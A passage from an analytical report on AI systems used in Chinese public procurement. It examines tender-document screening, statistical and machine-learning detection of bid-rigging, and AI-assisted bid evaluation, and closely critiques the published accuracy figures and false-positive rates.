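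Suppose the Hefei tender required a previous wall-repair contract worth at least 2 million yuan, and the notice still applied. The software would find the sentence among the qualifications and classify it as a demand for past work, which a fixed rule would link to the notice. The language model would then read the project description to see whether the exception applied, which is unlikely for an ordinary wall. If it did not, the report would quote the sentence, cite the notice and explain why the exception did not apply. An official could delete the requirement, or keep it if the wall belonged to, for example, a 300-metre tower that needed unusual methods.

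If this was the rule, the violation was fairly easy to detect, because applying a blanket ban on past-work requirements takes much less interpretation than recognising measurements copied from one company's product. Xinhua nonetheless presents the case as proof that the model can find hidden irregularities.

The same clause could also be lawful in another province, because the national regulations do not ban every demand for relevant experience. A city that borrowed Hefei's tool without changing the tool's local rules would therefore flag lawful clauses, and could miss conditions its own province forbids.

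### What the accuracy figures measure

| City | Work reported | Figure for reliability | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hefei | About 36,000 tender documents since the start of 2025; 3,264 questionable clauses | Experts unanimously adopted the results in 91.17% of 657 cases | Human experts; Xinhua does not say who chose them |
| Guangzhou | 4,100 projects | 95% "accuracy" | Apparently the trading group that runs the system |
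| Shijiazhuang | No total given | Over 95% "precision" | No evaluator named |

Hefei's figure has the clearest basis. It works out to 599 cases in which all the experts agreed with the software and 58 in which at least one did not. But Xinhua describes the cases only as "AI-monitored" projects, so some may concern the evaluation of bids instead of tender documents. Xinhua also does not report how many of the 3,264 clauses tenderers later changed.

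Chen does not define Guangzhou's 95 per cent figure, which could mean very different things. If it refers to individual checkpoints, the platform makes about seven mistakes per document, because it applies 137 checkpoints to each. If it refers to whole documents, the platform made a mistake in about 205 of the 4,100 projects. It could also mean that one alert in twenty was a false positive. Shijiazhuang's "precision" figure is just as unclear. In statistics, precision is the share of alerts that are correct, but Xie describes no test and may be using the word loosely.

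A high accuracy score is also easy to get when most documents have no bad clauses. Hefei's model flagged about one clause for every 11 documents, so at least 91 per cent of the documents had no flagged clause. If the flagged clauses were the only bad ones, software that approved every document without checking it would be right at least 91 per cent of the time.

Missed clauses matter more for corruption, and none of the three cities has reported how many its system misses. Suppose a set of documents contains 200 unlawful clauses, and the software raises 100 alerts, 95 of them correct. Its precision is 95 per cent, but it has missed 105 clauses, more than half. To estimate the number missed, a city would have to ask lawyers to read a random sample of the documents that passed, or insert known bad clauses and count how many the software finds. Agreement between experts and the software measures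 missed clauses only if the experts also check documents without alerts.

The claims about speed are more convincing. Guangzhou's platform produces a report in three to five minutes, while a person reading the document clause by clause takes several hours. Yet Chen puts the efficiency gain at just over 60 per cent, much less than those times imply. Perhaps the 60 per cent includes the time staff spend checking the report. Even the smaller gain would allow a city to examine every tender document instead of a sample.

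### What the wording cannot reveal

Some projects need a condition that few companies can meet. For example, a hospital may need a scanner that works with its existing equipment, and only two manufacturers may make one. A bribed engineer could write the same requirement as an honest one, so someone has to know the equipment, the market and the hospital's needs to tell them apart.

A trading centre could check all the conditions in a tender document against its records of companies' qualifications and past work, and warn the tenderer if only three or four firms met them all. This would catch combinations like the one in the road example. Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist, told Lü that analysing tender documents and project parameters in bulk can expose tailor-made conditions earlier. The press accounts of Hefei, Guangzhou and Shijiazhuang do not describe a count of eligible companies.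 A low count would not prove favouritism, because the hospital's scanner would also produce one.

False positives can cause harm, because a tenderer under pressure to clear every alert may delete a condition that keeps inexperienced builders away from a dangerous job. It would be safer to let the tenderer keep the condition if an engineer explains in writing why it is needed and someone outside the tendering team reads the explanation.

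A fast check may also help dishonest drafters. If they can resubmit a document within minutes of reading the report, they can keep rewording a condition until the alert disappears. The trading centre could counter this by saving every version and showing supervisors which conditions changed.

The software has no access to a private agreement between an official and a company. In Feng's case, the parameters alone would not have revealed the payment of more than 200,000 yuan. Investigators reached the 2020 project through the street-lighting case, several years after he set the parameters.

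Rival manufacturers might have noticed sooner, because they can recognise a competitor's data sheet. The rules on tenderers' duties encourage tenderers to publish tender documents early for projects that affect the public interest or attract wide attention. That would give rivals more time to spot a copied specification and ask the tenderer to change it.

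## Detecting collusion among bidders

Even when a tender's conditions are fair, companies can agree on who will win. A cover bid may look normal on its own, so detection tools compare the bids with one another and with the same companies' behavior in earlier tenders. They check technical traces, similarities between documents, prices, and records of which companies bid together.

### Technical traces

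Bidders leave traces when they prepare and upload their files. A tendering platform can record the IP address, which identifies an internet connection, and machine codes, which identify parts of a computer such as its network card. If three supposed rivals upload their bids from one computer, the same person probably handled all three.

Cost-estimating software can leave another trace. It often requires a licence key, typically a small device that plugs into the computer, and saves the key's number in the file. *安徽省公路水运工程建设招投标违法违规典型案例* (2026), a notice from Anhui's transport department (安徽省交通运输厅), describes a case in which two bidders for a road upgrade in Huaiyuan county submitted cost files with the same key number. The county transport bureau concluded that they had colluded and fined each company 38,329.15 yuan. The notice does not mention AI, and comparing the two numbers does not require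 it.

A shared IP address is weaker evidence than a shared key. Two honest companies may rent offices in the same building, or upload their bids from the same hotel on deadline day. Bidders with different addresses may still be colluding, because a ring can use a separate computer and connection for each company.

### Similar text, images and mistakes

A ring that enters five companies in a tender needs five bid documents. Writing five different technical plans is slow, so the ring may write one and alter it for the other companies. Software can search the bids for similarities that remain.

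A tool for detecting collusion would typically split each bid into passages and set aside the wording that every bidder had to copy from the tender document. It would then turn each remaining passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers even if someone has changed the words. It can similarly reduce images to short codes. The tool then compares every bid with every other. A tender with 100 bids has 4,950 pairs, far more than a review committee could read side by side.

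Hefei's model went through four stages of development, according to Chen Daxing of the city's trading centre, cited by Xinhua. The developers trained it on tens of thousands of documents, fine-tuned it on thousands of projects (further training on examples of the work it would do), checked it against hundreds of cases and finally ran live trials. Training on real projects probably matters a good deal, because although any language model can detect that two paragraphs are alike, it needs to have seen many bids to learn which similarities are normal.

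In a tender for a sewer pipeline, the model found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typos in the documents of two bidders that were supposed to have worked independently.

The shared typos are the strongest evidence of collusion among the three figures. Two engineers may describe the same way of laying a pipe in similar words, and both may use the manufacturer's picture of it, but they are unlikely to misspell the same 44 words. However, both companies could have copied all the typos from one badly typed plan. The match would then prove a common source, but investigators would still have to find out whether that source was a bidding ring or a file that many companies use. Xinhua does not report what happened to the two bidders.

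By June 2026, Hefei's model had screened more than 200,000 bid documents and given the police technical support in 324 bid-rigging cases, according to an Anhui Daily report that 凤凰网 cites. (These are bidders' offers, not the tender documents that the model checks for unfair clauses.)

The model is hard to judge from these two numbers. One tender brings in several bid documents, and one police case may cover dozens of tenders, so dividing 324 by 200,000 does not give a success rate. "Support" is also vague. The model may have raised the first alert in a case, or the police may have had a tip-off and then used the model to compare the files. Either would be useful, but only the first would show that the model finds collusion nobody had noticed.

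### When the law treats similarity as collusion

The State Council's implementing regulations for the Tendering and Bidding Law give such matches unusual legal weight. Article 40 deems bidders to have colluded in any of six situations:

- the same person or organisation prepared their bid documents
- the same person or organisation handled the bidding for them
- their documents name the same person as a member of the project management team
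- their documents are abnormally similar, or their prices differ in a regular pattern
- pages from one bidder's documents turn up in another's
- their deposits came from the same account

Because the regulations use the word "deems", a supervising department has to prove only that the bids are abnormally similar, not that the companies met or agreed on anything. This makes enforcement much easier, since colluding companies have no reason to put their agreement on paper. But the regulations do not define "abnormally", so a lot depends on how a department interprets it.

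A department may need little more than matching text to reject bids, as a recent case shows. The Finance Ministry's rules on buying goods and services by tender contain almost the same list, and 凤凰网安徽's *投标文件段落内容雷同甚至错别字都一致* (2026) reproduces a decision based on them by the finance bureau in Wuhu, another city in Anhui. Two instrument companies had bid for a project at a vocational college. Several long passages in their after-sales service plans were identical, including the sections on service rules and the customer response centre. The plans also shared errors, such as writing 转人 for 转入 ("transfer to") and calling the purchase "this construction project". On 16 November 2026, the bureau declared both bids invalid.

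The two characters in the first slip, 人 and 入, look nearly the same, and software that reads scanned pages easily confuses them. The second slip suggests that someone reused text from a building contract. So the passages may well predate this tender. One person may have written both plans, or both companies may have copied the same after-sales text from the internet. The decision cites no evidence of contact between the companies, and under the deeming rule the bureau did not need any.

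Honest bids can resemble each other for several reasons. Tender documents usually include forms that every bidder must fill in, and standard texts such as Huainan's model document repeat the same wording across tenders. Builders cite the same national standards. Two companies that offer the same pump will use the same photograph of it.

AI writing tools are a newer reason that bids may match without collusion. If two companies ask the same language model for a safety plan for digging trenches, they may get plans with the same structure and some of the same sentences, even if neither knows the other is bidding. The February 2026 guidelines allow bidders to use AI, so this will probably become common. As more companies use language models, matching paragraphs should become weaker evidence of collusion. Shared typos should remain fairly strong evidence because language models seldom misspell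 words.

A trading centre can rule out many innocent matches by checking how rare the matching text is. A paragraph that appears in 3,000 of 200,000 past bids is evidently in common use, but one that appears in only two bids, both for the same sewer, is much harder to explain innocently. Hefei has a large enough archive for this comparison, but Xinhua does not report whether the model makes it. Lü warns that the algorithm's result alone cannot establish collusion, even when two documents are highly similar.

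### Prices that are too close together

A cover bid has to lose but still look plausible, so colluding bidders tend to set it slightly above the chosen winner's price. The prices are then closer together than they would be in real competition.

A common measure of the spread of bids is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids (roughly, how far a typical bid lies from the average) divided by the average bid. Dividing by the average lets investigators compare the spread across contracts of very different sizes, such as a village culvert and a motorway.

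| Bids | Average | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 101, 102, 103 | 101.5 | 1.29 | 1.3% |
| 88, 95, 104, 113 | 100 | 10.86 | 10.9% |

The first row looks suspicious because companies that work out their prices independently rarely end up so close. Their costs differ if, for example, one owns its excavators and another rents them, or if one has a quarry nearby, and a company that is short of work will accept a thin margin. The equal steps of 1 could also count as a "regular pattern" under the deeming rule.

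A purchase of concrete in central China in 2024 produced prices like these. 刘 reports that an employee of the buyer assigned each of three lots to a different company in advance. The employee told each company to bid 41 per cent below the city's published reference price on its own lot, and one or two percentage points higher on the other two. With a reference price of 100, the winner would bid 59 and the others 60 or 61, which gives a coefficient of variation between 1.0 and 1.9 per cent. The winning bids for the first two lots were about 9.82 million yuan each, roughly a third below the price ceiling of 15 million, so they would have looked like a good deal to an official who checked only the discount.

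Companies that aren't colluding can still bid similar prices. Builders often work from the same official price lists and labour norms, and a low price ceiling keeps bids within a narrow range. Under some scoring rules, the price nearest an average scores best, which rewards companies for guessing what the others will bid.

There is also no single value that separates rigged from honest tenders. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, give figures for several markets where the authorities had found cartels. The median coefficient of variation is the value for the middle tender in each group:

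| Market | Rigged tenders | Competitive tenders |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland A | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Switzerland B | 2.3% | 7.8% |
| Switzerland C | 6.0% | 9.9% |
| Switzerland D | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| Brazil, oil infrastructure | 6.1% | 16.1% |

Rigging reduced the figure in all of these markets, but the figure for a typical rigged tender in Brazil was nearly the same as for a typical honest one in the first Swiss market. Rigged and competitive tenders also overlap within a single market. Flagging every tender below 4.6 per cent in that Swiss market would catch half the rigged ones, but it would also wrongly flag almost a quarter of the competitive ones. A city would need to know what is normal for its own road or water projects before choosing a limit.

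The position of the lowest bid can also help reveal collusion. In Swiss cartels, the gap between the two lowest bids grew while the losing bids moved closer together. The "relative distance" measures this pattern by dividing that gap by the standard deviation of the losing bids. For bids of 100, 106, 107 and 108, the gap is 6 and the standard deviation is 1, so the relative distance is 6. For bids of 100, 103, 108 and 115, it is about 0.5.

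Some collusion spreads prices out. *Идентификация картелей на электронных аукционах госзакупок* (Efimov, 2024) describes a scheme known as the "ram" in Russian online auctions, where each company can see the current price and undercut it. In one case, two companies cut the price within seconds to 76 and then 81 per cent below the starting price, without intending to take the contract. Honest bidders lost interest. The other two members of the cartel had offered reductions of 1 and 0.5 per cent. The four prices have a coefficient of variation of about 74 per cent, so an alert for bunched prices would have missed the case.

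### From single statistics to trained models

Researchers have tried to detect collusion by having software learn from many price statistics at once. Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, studied groups of three companies. They took every tender in which the same three had bid and calculated the statistics from those three companies' bids alone. This helps when a small cartel faces honest competitors whose prices would otherwise hide the collusion. The best models classified about 95 per cent of the groups correctly in Japan and about 90 per cent in Switzerland and Italy.

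In *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging*, Huber and Imhof (2021) trained an image-recognition network to tell collusion from competition using plots of bids. They rescaled the bids in each tender so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 1, then plotted one company's bids against those of its rivals. When companies compete, some dots fall in the lower left corner because two companies bid low in the same tender. Cartel members avoid doing that, so the corner stays nearly empty. The network was right about 90 per cent of the time when it was trained and tested on data from the same country, either Switzerland or Japan. Its accuracy was 85 to 86 per cent when it was trained on Japanese plots and tested on Swiss ones, and 79 per cent when it was trained on Swiss plots and tested on Japanese ones.

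Good results can also rest on very little data. Efimov started with 89,000 auctions and the texts of more than 1,100 cartel cases, but could match only 20 of the auctions to cases. He added 20 that he assumed were honest, and tested his model on 30 per cent of the 40, or 12 auctions. Its 91 per cent accuracy therefore means it made one mistake.

### Companies that keep meeting

Tendering records can also show which companies bid together over several years and which of them win. In August 2026, Anhui's development and reform commission and five other departments began a campaign against bid-rigging that relies partly on these patterns. According to 安徽新闻网's *亮剑招投标乱象* (2026), the province's digital systems, including its tendering model, will search for "professional" cover bidders that almost never win, companies that regularly bid as a group, and "bid kings" that win abnormally often.

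A low success rate is a crude sign of collusion, because weak companies also lose often. Looking at which companies a bidder loses to is more informative. *Recurrent losers* (Villamil and Kertész, 2026) does this for 200,065 public works contracts that district offices in the Philippines awarded between 2017 and 2025. The method needs only the names of the bidders and the winner, so it works without records of the losing prices.

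They divided the contracts into 564 markets, each consisting of one district office during one three-year term of Congress. For every pair of companies that had met in at least three tenders, they counted how often one won when both took part, and compared this with what would happen if every bidder in a tender had the same chance. Suppose companies A and B meet in five tenders with four bidders each, and B wins all five. With equal chances, the probability is (1/4)^5, or about 1 in 1,000. B's wins would be much less surprising if A and B had been the only bidders each time, because the probability would be 1 in 32.

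Some of the 245,368 relationships tested would look unusual by chance, so Villamil and Kertész applied a standard correction that aims to keep the expected share of chance results among those reported (the false discovery rate) at 5 per cent. They also required at least three wins. This left 8,728 relationships in 407 markets, and in 84 per cent of them the losing company had never won a tender that both entered. In one office, two companies both entered 171 tenders, of which one won 164 and the other won none. About 22 per cent of the contested tenders that the method could assess included at least one reported relationship between the winner and a loser.

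In the 5 per cent figure, a result counts as false only if the two companies really had equal chances, so the figure does not mean that 95 per cent of the reported pairs colluded. A builder with lower costs or better machines will repeatedly beat a weak rival, and the test will correctly report unequal chances even without collusion. The study has no list of proven rigged tenders to check against, so nobody can calculate how many innocent pairs it flagged.

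Official investigations give the method some support. The public works department had referred three district offices for suspected bid-rigging, and two of them were among the twelve offices with the largest share of affected tenders. The third, at 27 per cent, was close to the average for offices with any reported relationships. The method also misses cartels whose members stay out of one another's tenders, and it may miss those whose members take turns so evenly that each wins about as often as it would by chance.

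Imhof and colleagues combined bidding records with prices. Their model is a graph neural network, software that learns from items and the links between them. Each item is a tender, described by nine price statistics. The model links two tenders if they share bidders, and the strength of the link is

(bidders in both tenders ÷ bidders in either) × exp(−(time between them)² ÷ λ).

If companies A, B, C and D bid for one road and B, C, D and E for another, three of the five companies appear in both, so the first part is 0.6. The second part is 1 for tenders held at the same time and shrinks as the time between them grows, at a rate (λ) that the model learns. The model then blends each tender's price statistics with those of its neighbours twice, giving more weight to stronger links. A rigged tender with unremarkable prices can still stand out if the same companies' other tenders look rigged.

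The data covered 13 markets in seven countries, mostly for road building and civil engineering. In the main test, the researchers trained the model on seven markets in Switzerland and the Japanese region of Okinawa and tested it on an eighth, repeating this until each had served as the test. Average accuracy was 91 per cent, against 76 per cent for an older method that used only price statistics. They then added Brazil, Finland and Sweden, and average accuracy fell to 84 per cent. Adding up the published results for each market gives the error rates:

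| Test | Competitive tenders wrongly flagged | Rigged tenders missed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 markets in Switzerland and Okinawa | 106 of 1,168 (9%) | 145 of 1,744 (8%) |
| 11 markets, with Brazil, Finland and Sweden | 270 of 1,706 (16%) | 309 of 2,061 (15%) |
| School milk in Ohio | 186 of 692 (27%) | 156 of 200 (78%) |

Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the labels. The researchers mostly counted a tender as rigged if it took place while a cartel was active, but cartel members sometimes really competed, and some collusion in Okinawa probably continued after the official investigation. The Ohio result is a real failure on tenders that mostly had only three bids, too few to form a clear pattern, and where rigging had hardly changed the prices. China's legal minimum is also three bids, so a price model might do well on rural road tenders with a hundred bidders and badly on a specialised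 contract with three.

### How many alerts would be right

Even error rates as low as those above can produce many false positives, because most tenders are presumably honest. In a hypothetical province, 500 of 10,000 tenders are rigged, and a tool catches 90 per cent of the rigged tenders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 450 rigged tenders and 475 honest ones.

| | Rigged | Honest | Total |
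|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| No alert | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The tool raises 925 alerts, of which 450 (49 per cent) are correct, so a flagged tender is slightly more likely to be honest than rigged. Yet the province could truthfully advertise the tool as about 95 per cent accurate, because it classifies 9,475 of the 10,000 tenders correctly.

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common rigging is. If 5,000 of the tenders were rigged, 95 per cent of the same tool's alerts would be correct, but if only 100 were rigged, the share would fall to 15 per cent. This is a reason for caution about the academic results. Imhof and Wallimann tested their models on samples in which exactly half the groups were collusive, and in the eight markets of the 2025 study about 60 per cent of the tenders were rigged. In the hypothetical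 province, a tool with the error rates from those eight markets would raise about 1,320 alerts, of which only 35 per cent would be correct.

Even so, officials who followed the tool's alerts would find a rigged tender about every second time, compared with once in 20 tries if they picked files at random. That accuracy is good if officials respond to an alert with a discreet review, but much less acceptable if they invalidate a bid on the alert alone.

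Requiring two kinds of evidence would make a larger share of alerts correct. Suppose the province had separate text and price tools, each with the error rates in the example, and acted only when both flagged a tender. If the tools' errors were unrelated, both would flag 405 rigged tenders and about 24 honest ones, so 94 per cent of these joint alerts would be correct. In practice the errors would overlap somewhat. Two honest companies that use the same commercial estimating software, for example, might produce both similar documents and similar prices.

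Adding indicators leads to more false alerts if any one of them can raise an alert. Guangzhou's platform has more than 80, including one for abnormal prices. If each of 80 independent indicators wrongly fired on 1 per cent of honest tenders, 55 per cent of honest tenders would set off at least one. The platform sorts its indicators into four tiers (core, warning, abnormal and extended), which may be meant to give weak signals less weight than strong ones. Chen does not explain how the tiers combine, or how many of the more than 138,000 projects analysed led to an alert.

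Outsiders could judge a collusion detector by three rates: the share of rigged tenders it catches, the share of honest tenders it flags, and the share of its alerts that are correct. The published accounts of the Hefei and Guangzhou systems give none of them. Hefei's 91.17 per cent measures agreement with experts, and Guangzhou's accuracy figures are for checking tender documents and assisting evaluation. The 324 police cases show that Hefei's alerts have sometimes been useful, but the city has not reported how many alerts did not lead to a case.

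The share of correct alerts should be the easiest of the three to publish, because a trading centre could record what investigators concluded about each alert. Estimating the share of rigged tenders caught would again require a random sample of files without alerts. In the hypothetical province, 9,075 files would have no alert, and only 50 of them, or about one in 180, would be rigged tenders.

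## AI assistance in evaluating bids

After the deadline, the review committee checks that each bid is complete and valid, verifies the company's qualifications and past work, and judges its technical plan. AI can already do most of the checks for completeness and validity and, where good records exist, much of the verification. In the best-documented Chinese systems, experts judge technical plans for construction, either with advice from AI or on their own.

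Paperwork takes up most of the experts' time. Zhejiang's water department told Ji that in a ten-hour evaluation, experts may spend seven hours checking qualifications, past projects and staff. With ten bidders, that leaves 18 minutes for each technical plan. Experts are also drawn at random, so they may have to judge work outside their specialty. A river specialist may know little about reservoirs, and a cost specialist may be a poor judge of building methods. Experts who lack the relevant knowledge tend to go by feeling, which makes it hard to tell a biased score from an uninformed one.

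### What each task requires

The tasks differ in where the answer comes from, as the bids for a county road show:

| Task | Typical question | Where the answer lies | Main difficulty for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness and validity | Is the price below the ceiling? | In the bid | Finding the right page |
| Qualifications and past work | Did the company build the three roads it lists? | In outside records | Getting complete and reliable records |
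| Technical plan | Will this way of building the bridge work in the flood season? | In engineering judgement | There is no single right answer |

How much of an evaluation AI can take over depends on how the winner is chosen. If the lowest acceptable price wins, the committee mostly needs yes-or-no answers and arithmetic. A notice from the housing and construction bureau in Changzhou, a city in Jiangsu province, recommends automated evaluation for these tenders. When the choice depends on several criteria combined, the notice limits the software to preparing the data and doing the preliminary review.

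Lianyungang, in the same province, used its system in August 2026 on a water project with combined criteria. 扬子晚报's *AI评标15分钟完成！全省首个水利“机器管招投标”项目在连落地* (2026) reports that the AI evaluation took 15 minutes. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of the three tasks the software did.

### How Zhejiang built AI-ABES

Zhejiang's system for water projects, AI-ABES, covers all three tasks. It combines the Qwen model with examples and more than 2,000 review rules that the province's water engineers prepared. The rules cover 15 main types of structure, including dams, sea walls and tunnels. A specialist told Ji that the developers had adapted a general model to water engineering instead of building a specialist model from scratch.

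Suppose a tunnel tender requires bidders to explain how they would handle a sudden inflow of water. An engineer marks the passage in a sample bid that addresses this, then notes whether it covers pumps, monitoring and evacuation. The system needs enough of these examples to find the matching passage in a new bid and compare it with the rule. Otherwise, it might search the general safety chapter instead and report that the bidder gave no answer.

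The engineers' own preferences could also influence the rules. To limit this, two engineers marked each point independently, and a third settled any disagreement. Each engineer saw only a random selection of the scoring points. This probably also made the system harder to corrupt, since no engineer could tell a bidder how the whole evaluation worked.

Marking in pairs catches slips and personal quirks, but it cannot remove a bias that most water engineers share. If nearly all of them prefer a conventional way of building a dyke, the pairs will agree and the third engineer will never see the question. Ji does not report how often the pairs disagreed. Frequent disagreement on a point would suggest that it has no clear answer for the software to learn.

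### The Shangyu tender

AI-ABES recently checked bids from 288 bidders for a project to improve urban rivers in Shangyu, a district of Shaoxing. The system divided the requirements for a valid bid into 26 items and 122 checks, and finished checking all the bids in 29 minutes. Ji reports that this was 49 times as efficient as review by experts, and that checking one bid by hand takes about ten minutes.

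These figures are inconsistent. At ten minutes each, 288 bids would take 2,880 minutes, so finishing in 29 minutes is a speed-up of about 99, twice the published 49. To get 49, a person would have to check each bid in about five minutes. Perhaps the officials assumed that two experts would split the bids and finish in 1,440 minutes, which gives 49.7. Another of Ji's figures, that the software needs less than ten seconds per bid, is consistent with the total, because 29 minutes for 288 bids is about six seconds each.

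Both speed-ups exclude the time experts still have to spend confirming the results, and Ji does not report how long that took. If they spent only one minute on each bid, the whole job would take 317 minutes. The speed-up would then fall to about ninefold, which would still cut several days' work to an afternoon.

The stated accuracy is 99.9 per cent, but Ji does not say who measured it. The figure probably refers to individual checks. If it referred to whole bids, it could not come from this tender alone, because one wrong result among 288 would reduce it to 99.7 per cent. The software made 122 checks on each of 288 bids, or 35,136 in total. At that accuracy, about 35 would be wrong. If the errors fell at random, they would affect about 33 bids, or 11 per cent.

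A single error can matter a lot at this stage, since a bid that fails a basic requirement may be eliminated before anyone reads its technical plan. The experts are more likely to catch a wrongly failed bid than a wrongly passed one, because they will want to see the page that caused a failure but have no particular reason to check a pass. The committee could therefore review every failure and a random sample of the passes.

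### Checking claims against records

A bidder can list a bridge it never built or attach a forged certificate. Reading the bid more carefully may not expose this, so the software needs other information to compare the bid with.

Zhejiang's records used to be spread across 26 tendering platforms with different rules and unconnected data. The province replaced these with a single platform on 20 October 2026, according to 王 and 郑 (2026) in *26个小平台合一， 浙江上线省统一招投标交易平台*. AI-ABES uses data from this platform and the water department's own records to check companies' past projects and credit. Bidders also fill in structured forms on the platform, which cuts the time to prepare a bid from two days to one hour, according to 王 and 郑. The forms should also help the software, since a date in a labelled box is much easier to find than one in a thousand-page file.

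Records from other provinces are harder to get. Ji reports that Zhejiang still sends letters to confirm work that a company says it did elsewhere. Zhejiang also publishes information after the tender, which lets rivals challenge false claims.

Even complete records can fail to expose bid-rigging. The ring in Nanxian county used the names of eight real building companies. Their licences and past projects could all have been genuine, so this kind of check might have passed every bid. A record shows that a company won a contract, but it may not show that the company's own engineers did the work or that they will work on the next job.

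Guangzhou goes further: AI scores the objective items, and experts then confirm the scores. Chen reports accuracy of more than 93 per cent on some construction projects and an efficiency gain of nearly 60 per cent. An objective item might give two points for each similar bridge, up to a maximum of six. Adding up the points is simple, but deciding which bridges are similar takes judgement. This may be why the accuracy figure is lower than Zhejiang's, although the two figures may also measure different things.

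If an error rate of 7 per cent applies to each item scored, a bid with ten items has only a 48 per cent chance of having every score right. An expert who confirmed the scores without checking them would approve at least one mistake in about half of such bids.

Developers can reduce one source of error by not using the language model for arithmetic. iFLYTEK, which built Hefei's model with the trading centre, describes this design in a company announcement on 财经网, *科大讯飞发布招采全链路AI智能体平台 招采行业迈入AI原生新阶段* (2026). The model finds the evidence in the bid, while separate rules and formulas check the score and keep a record that an expert can trace. The formula will add up the bridges correctly, but it will still give two points for a bridge that the model has misread. iFLYTEK says that invented content falls to almost zero at key steps, but the only evidence it offers is a demonstration at its own launch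 event.

### Double-blind review in Shijiazhuang

In a double-blind review, the experts should not know whose bid they are reading, and the bidders should not know who the experts are. Hiding the bidders' names is meant to prevent collusion and "emotional scoring", a term used in a plan from the city of Xi'an, 西安市发展和改革委员会's *关于印发2025年推动招标投标创新改革持续优化营商环境工作实施方案的通知* (2025). Xi'an wanted at least half of its construction projects to use anonymous review in 2025.

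Shijiazhuang held its first AI-assisted double-blind review on 3 July 2026, with 29 bidders for the power supply to a building plot. The AI assessed the business part of the bids, which covers the company's qualifications and other objective points. Each expert received its initial results, with links to the pages they were based on, and could change any result they disagreed with. The platform logged every step.

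The head of the trading centre told Xie that five experts would have needed at least three hours to check the business part by hand, but took less than an hour and a half with the software. This is only about twice as fast, but unlike Zhejiang's figure, it seems to include the time people spent confirming the results, so it is probably a better guide to what a city would gain in practice.

Experts are supposed to spend the time saved on the technical plans. In this case the evaluation ran from 11.30 to 13.30. If the business part took nearly an hour and a half and the experts also judged the technical plans in that session, they had little more than a minute for each plan, which may be enough for a routine power connection but would not be enough for a dam.

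Anonymity is also hard to maintain when experts check the business part of a bid. A business licence carries the company's name, so an expert who opens it to confirm the AI's result learns who the bidder is. To keep the technical plans anonymous, the experts would have to score them first, or the platform would have to stop experts from matching a plan to a licence. Xie does not describe which method Shijiazhuang uses. A cleaner arrangement would have one group confirm the business results and another judge the plans without seeing any names. A bribed expert could still recognise a bidder's plan by a phrase agreed in advance.

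### Judging the technical plan

AI-ABES analyses the construction plan and the main technical methods and generates comments on them, but the experts assign the scores because the law makes evaluation the committee's job. The comments cover the same points for every bid, which should help experts assess matters outside their speciality. For example, a cost specialist who would not have thought to check tunnel drainage can see whether each bidder has dealt with it.

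Two other reviews seem to go further, but both concerned manufactured products. In Hefei, software produced a full report on a lift purchase in 15 minutes. Xinhua says the job would typically take five experts three and a half hours. The committee examined the report and approved it unanimously.

Hainan went furthest in October 2026. 中国政府采购报's *海南首例政府采购全流程AI评审落地* (2026) describes the province's first government purchase in which AI carried out the whole review, from suppliers' eligibility to technical parameters and price adjustments. The province was choosing suppliers of multifunction printers under a framework agreement that public bodies can later order from. There were 168 suppliers competing for 14 packages, and the review covered 1,014 technical items with 6,453 checkpoints. It took two and a half hours, more than ten hours less than a manual review. Experts who checked the results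 afterwards agreed with 99 per cent of them.

But a printer's technical parameters are mostly facts. It either prints 30 pages a minute or it does not, and the manufacturer's data sheet settles the question. Checking 6,453 such points is closer to the validity check in Shangyu than to deciding how to build a sluice gate on soft ground. (Hainan's finance department ran the project under the procurement system, so it probably falls outside the February guidelines in any case.)

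Research on grant applications gives some idea of how general models perform when there is no data sheet. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) compared models' scores with those of expert panels. The models' rankings agreed only weakly with the experts', and combining several models gave correlations 56 per cent as strong as those between the panels. The models did almost as well when given only the title and abstract. The paper therefore calls the scores "pattern-based guesses" rather than meaningful evaluations.

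The study used medium-sized models, and stronger ones may do better. Grant proposals also differ from construction plans, which must meet known engineering standards. Still, a trading centre could easily repeat the title-and-abstract test by giving its system only the introduction to each technical plan. If the comments or ratings hardly changed, the system would not be using the engineering details.

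Another approach is to compare plans directly. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) does this with applications to use scientific instruments. The model summarises two proposals and compares them before picking the better one, and it repeats this for every pair. The number of comparisons would rise from ten for five shortlisted bids to 41,328 for 288. A committee might find the model's reasons more useful than the ranking, since they would show where two plans differ.

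### Why agreement is not accuracy

Agreement figures like Hainan's 99 per cent show how often experts accepted the software's results. The share of results that were correct could be higher or lower. Experts may accept a wrong result if a forged certificate that the software missed also looks genuine to them, or reject a correct one if they are tired and overlook a page that the software found.

Hefei's adoption rate of 91.17 per cent has the same weakness, because the software may have been right in some of the 58 projects where at least one expert objected and wrong in some of the 599 that all the experts approved.

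Agreement between the experts and the AI is especially weak evidence if the experts see the AI's answer first. Lü warns that investigators who treat a system's output as fact may form preconceptions, and the same could happen to a review committee. Confirming a result is also less work than writing an objection. In Zhejiang, an expert whose scores differ from the AI's assessment may also trigger an alert.

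One Zhejiang pilot shows why this matters. The experts' scores deviated from the AI by 5.1 per cent on average, more than 75 per cent less than before they had its help, so the earlier gap must have been over 20 per cent. The water department told Ji that the AI gives all experts the same yardstick. (It is unclear how officials calculated the gap if the system gives no technical score. Perhaps it produces a rating that the experts do not see.)

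A smaller gap could mean that the experts now notice points they used to miss, or that they are just following the AI. Suppose a plan deserves 80 points. Five experts working alone give it 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90, which average 80. The AI's comments imply a score of 65. After reading them, the experts give 64, 66, 67, 68 and 70. Their scores are now much closer to the AI's and to one another, but their average of 67 is 13 points too low.

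A trading centre could measure accuracy by having a second committee evaluate the same bids without the AI's results. It could also plant known defects in bids, such as expired certificates, as it could in tender documents. The only real test of a technical plan is the finished work, which may take years. Even that test is incomplete because nobody builds the losing designs.

### How a good design can lose

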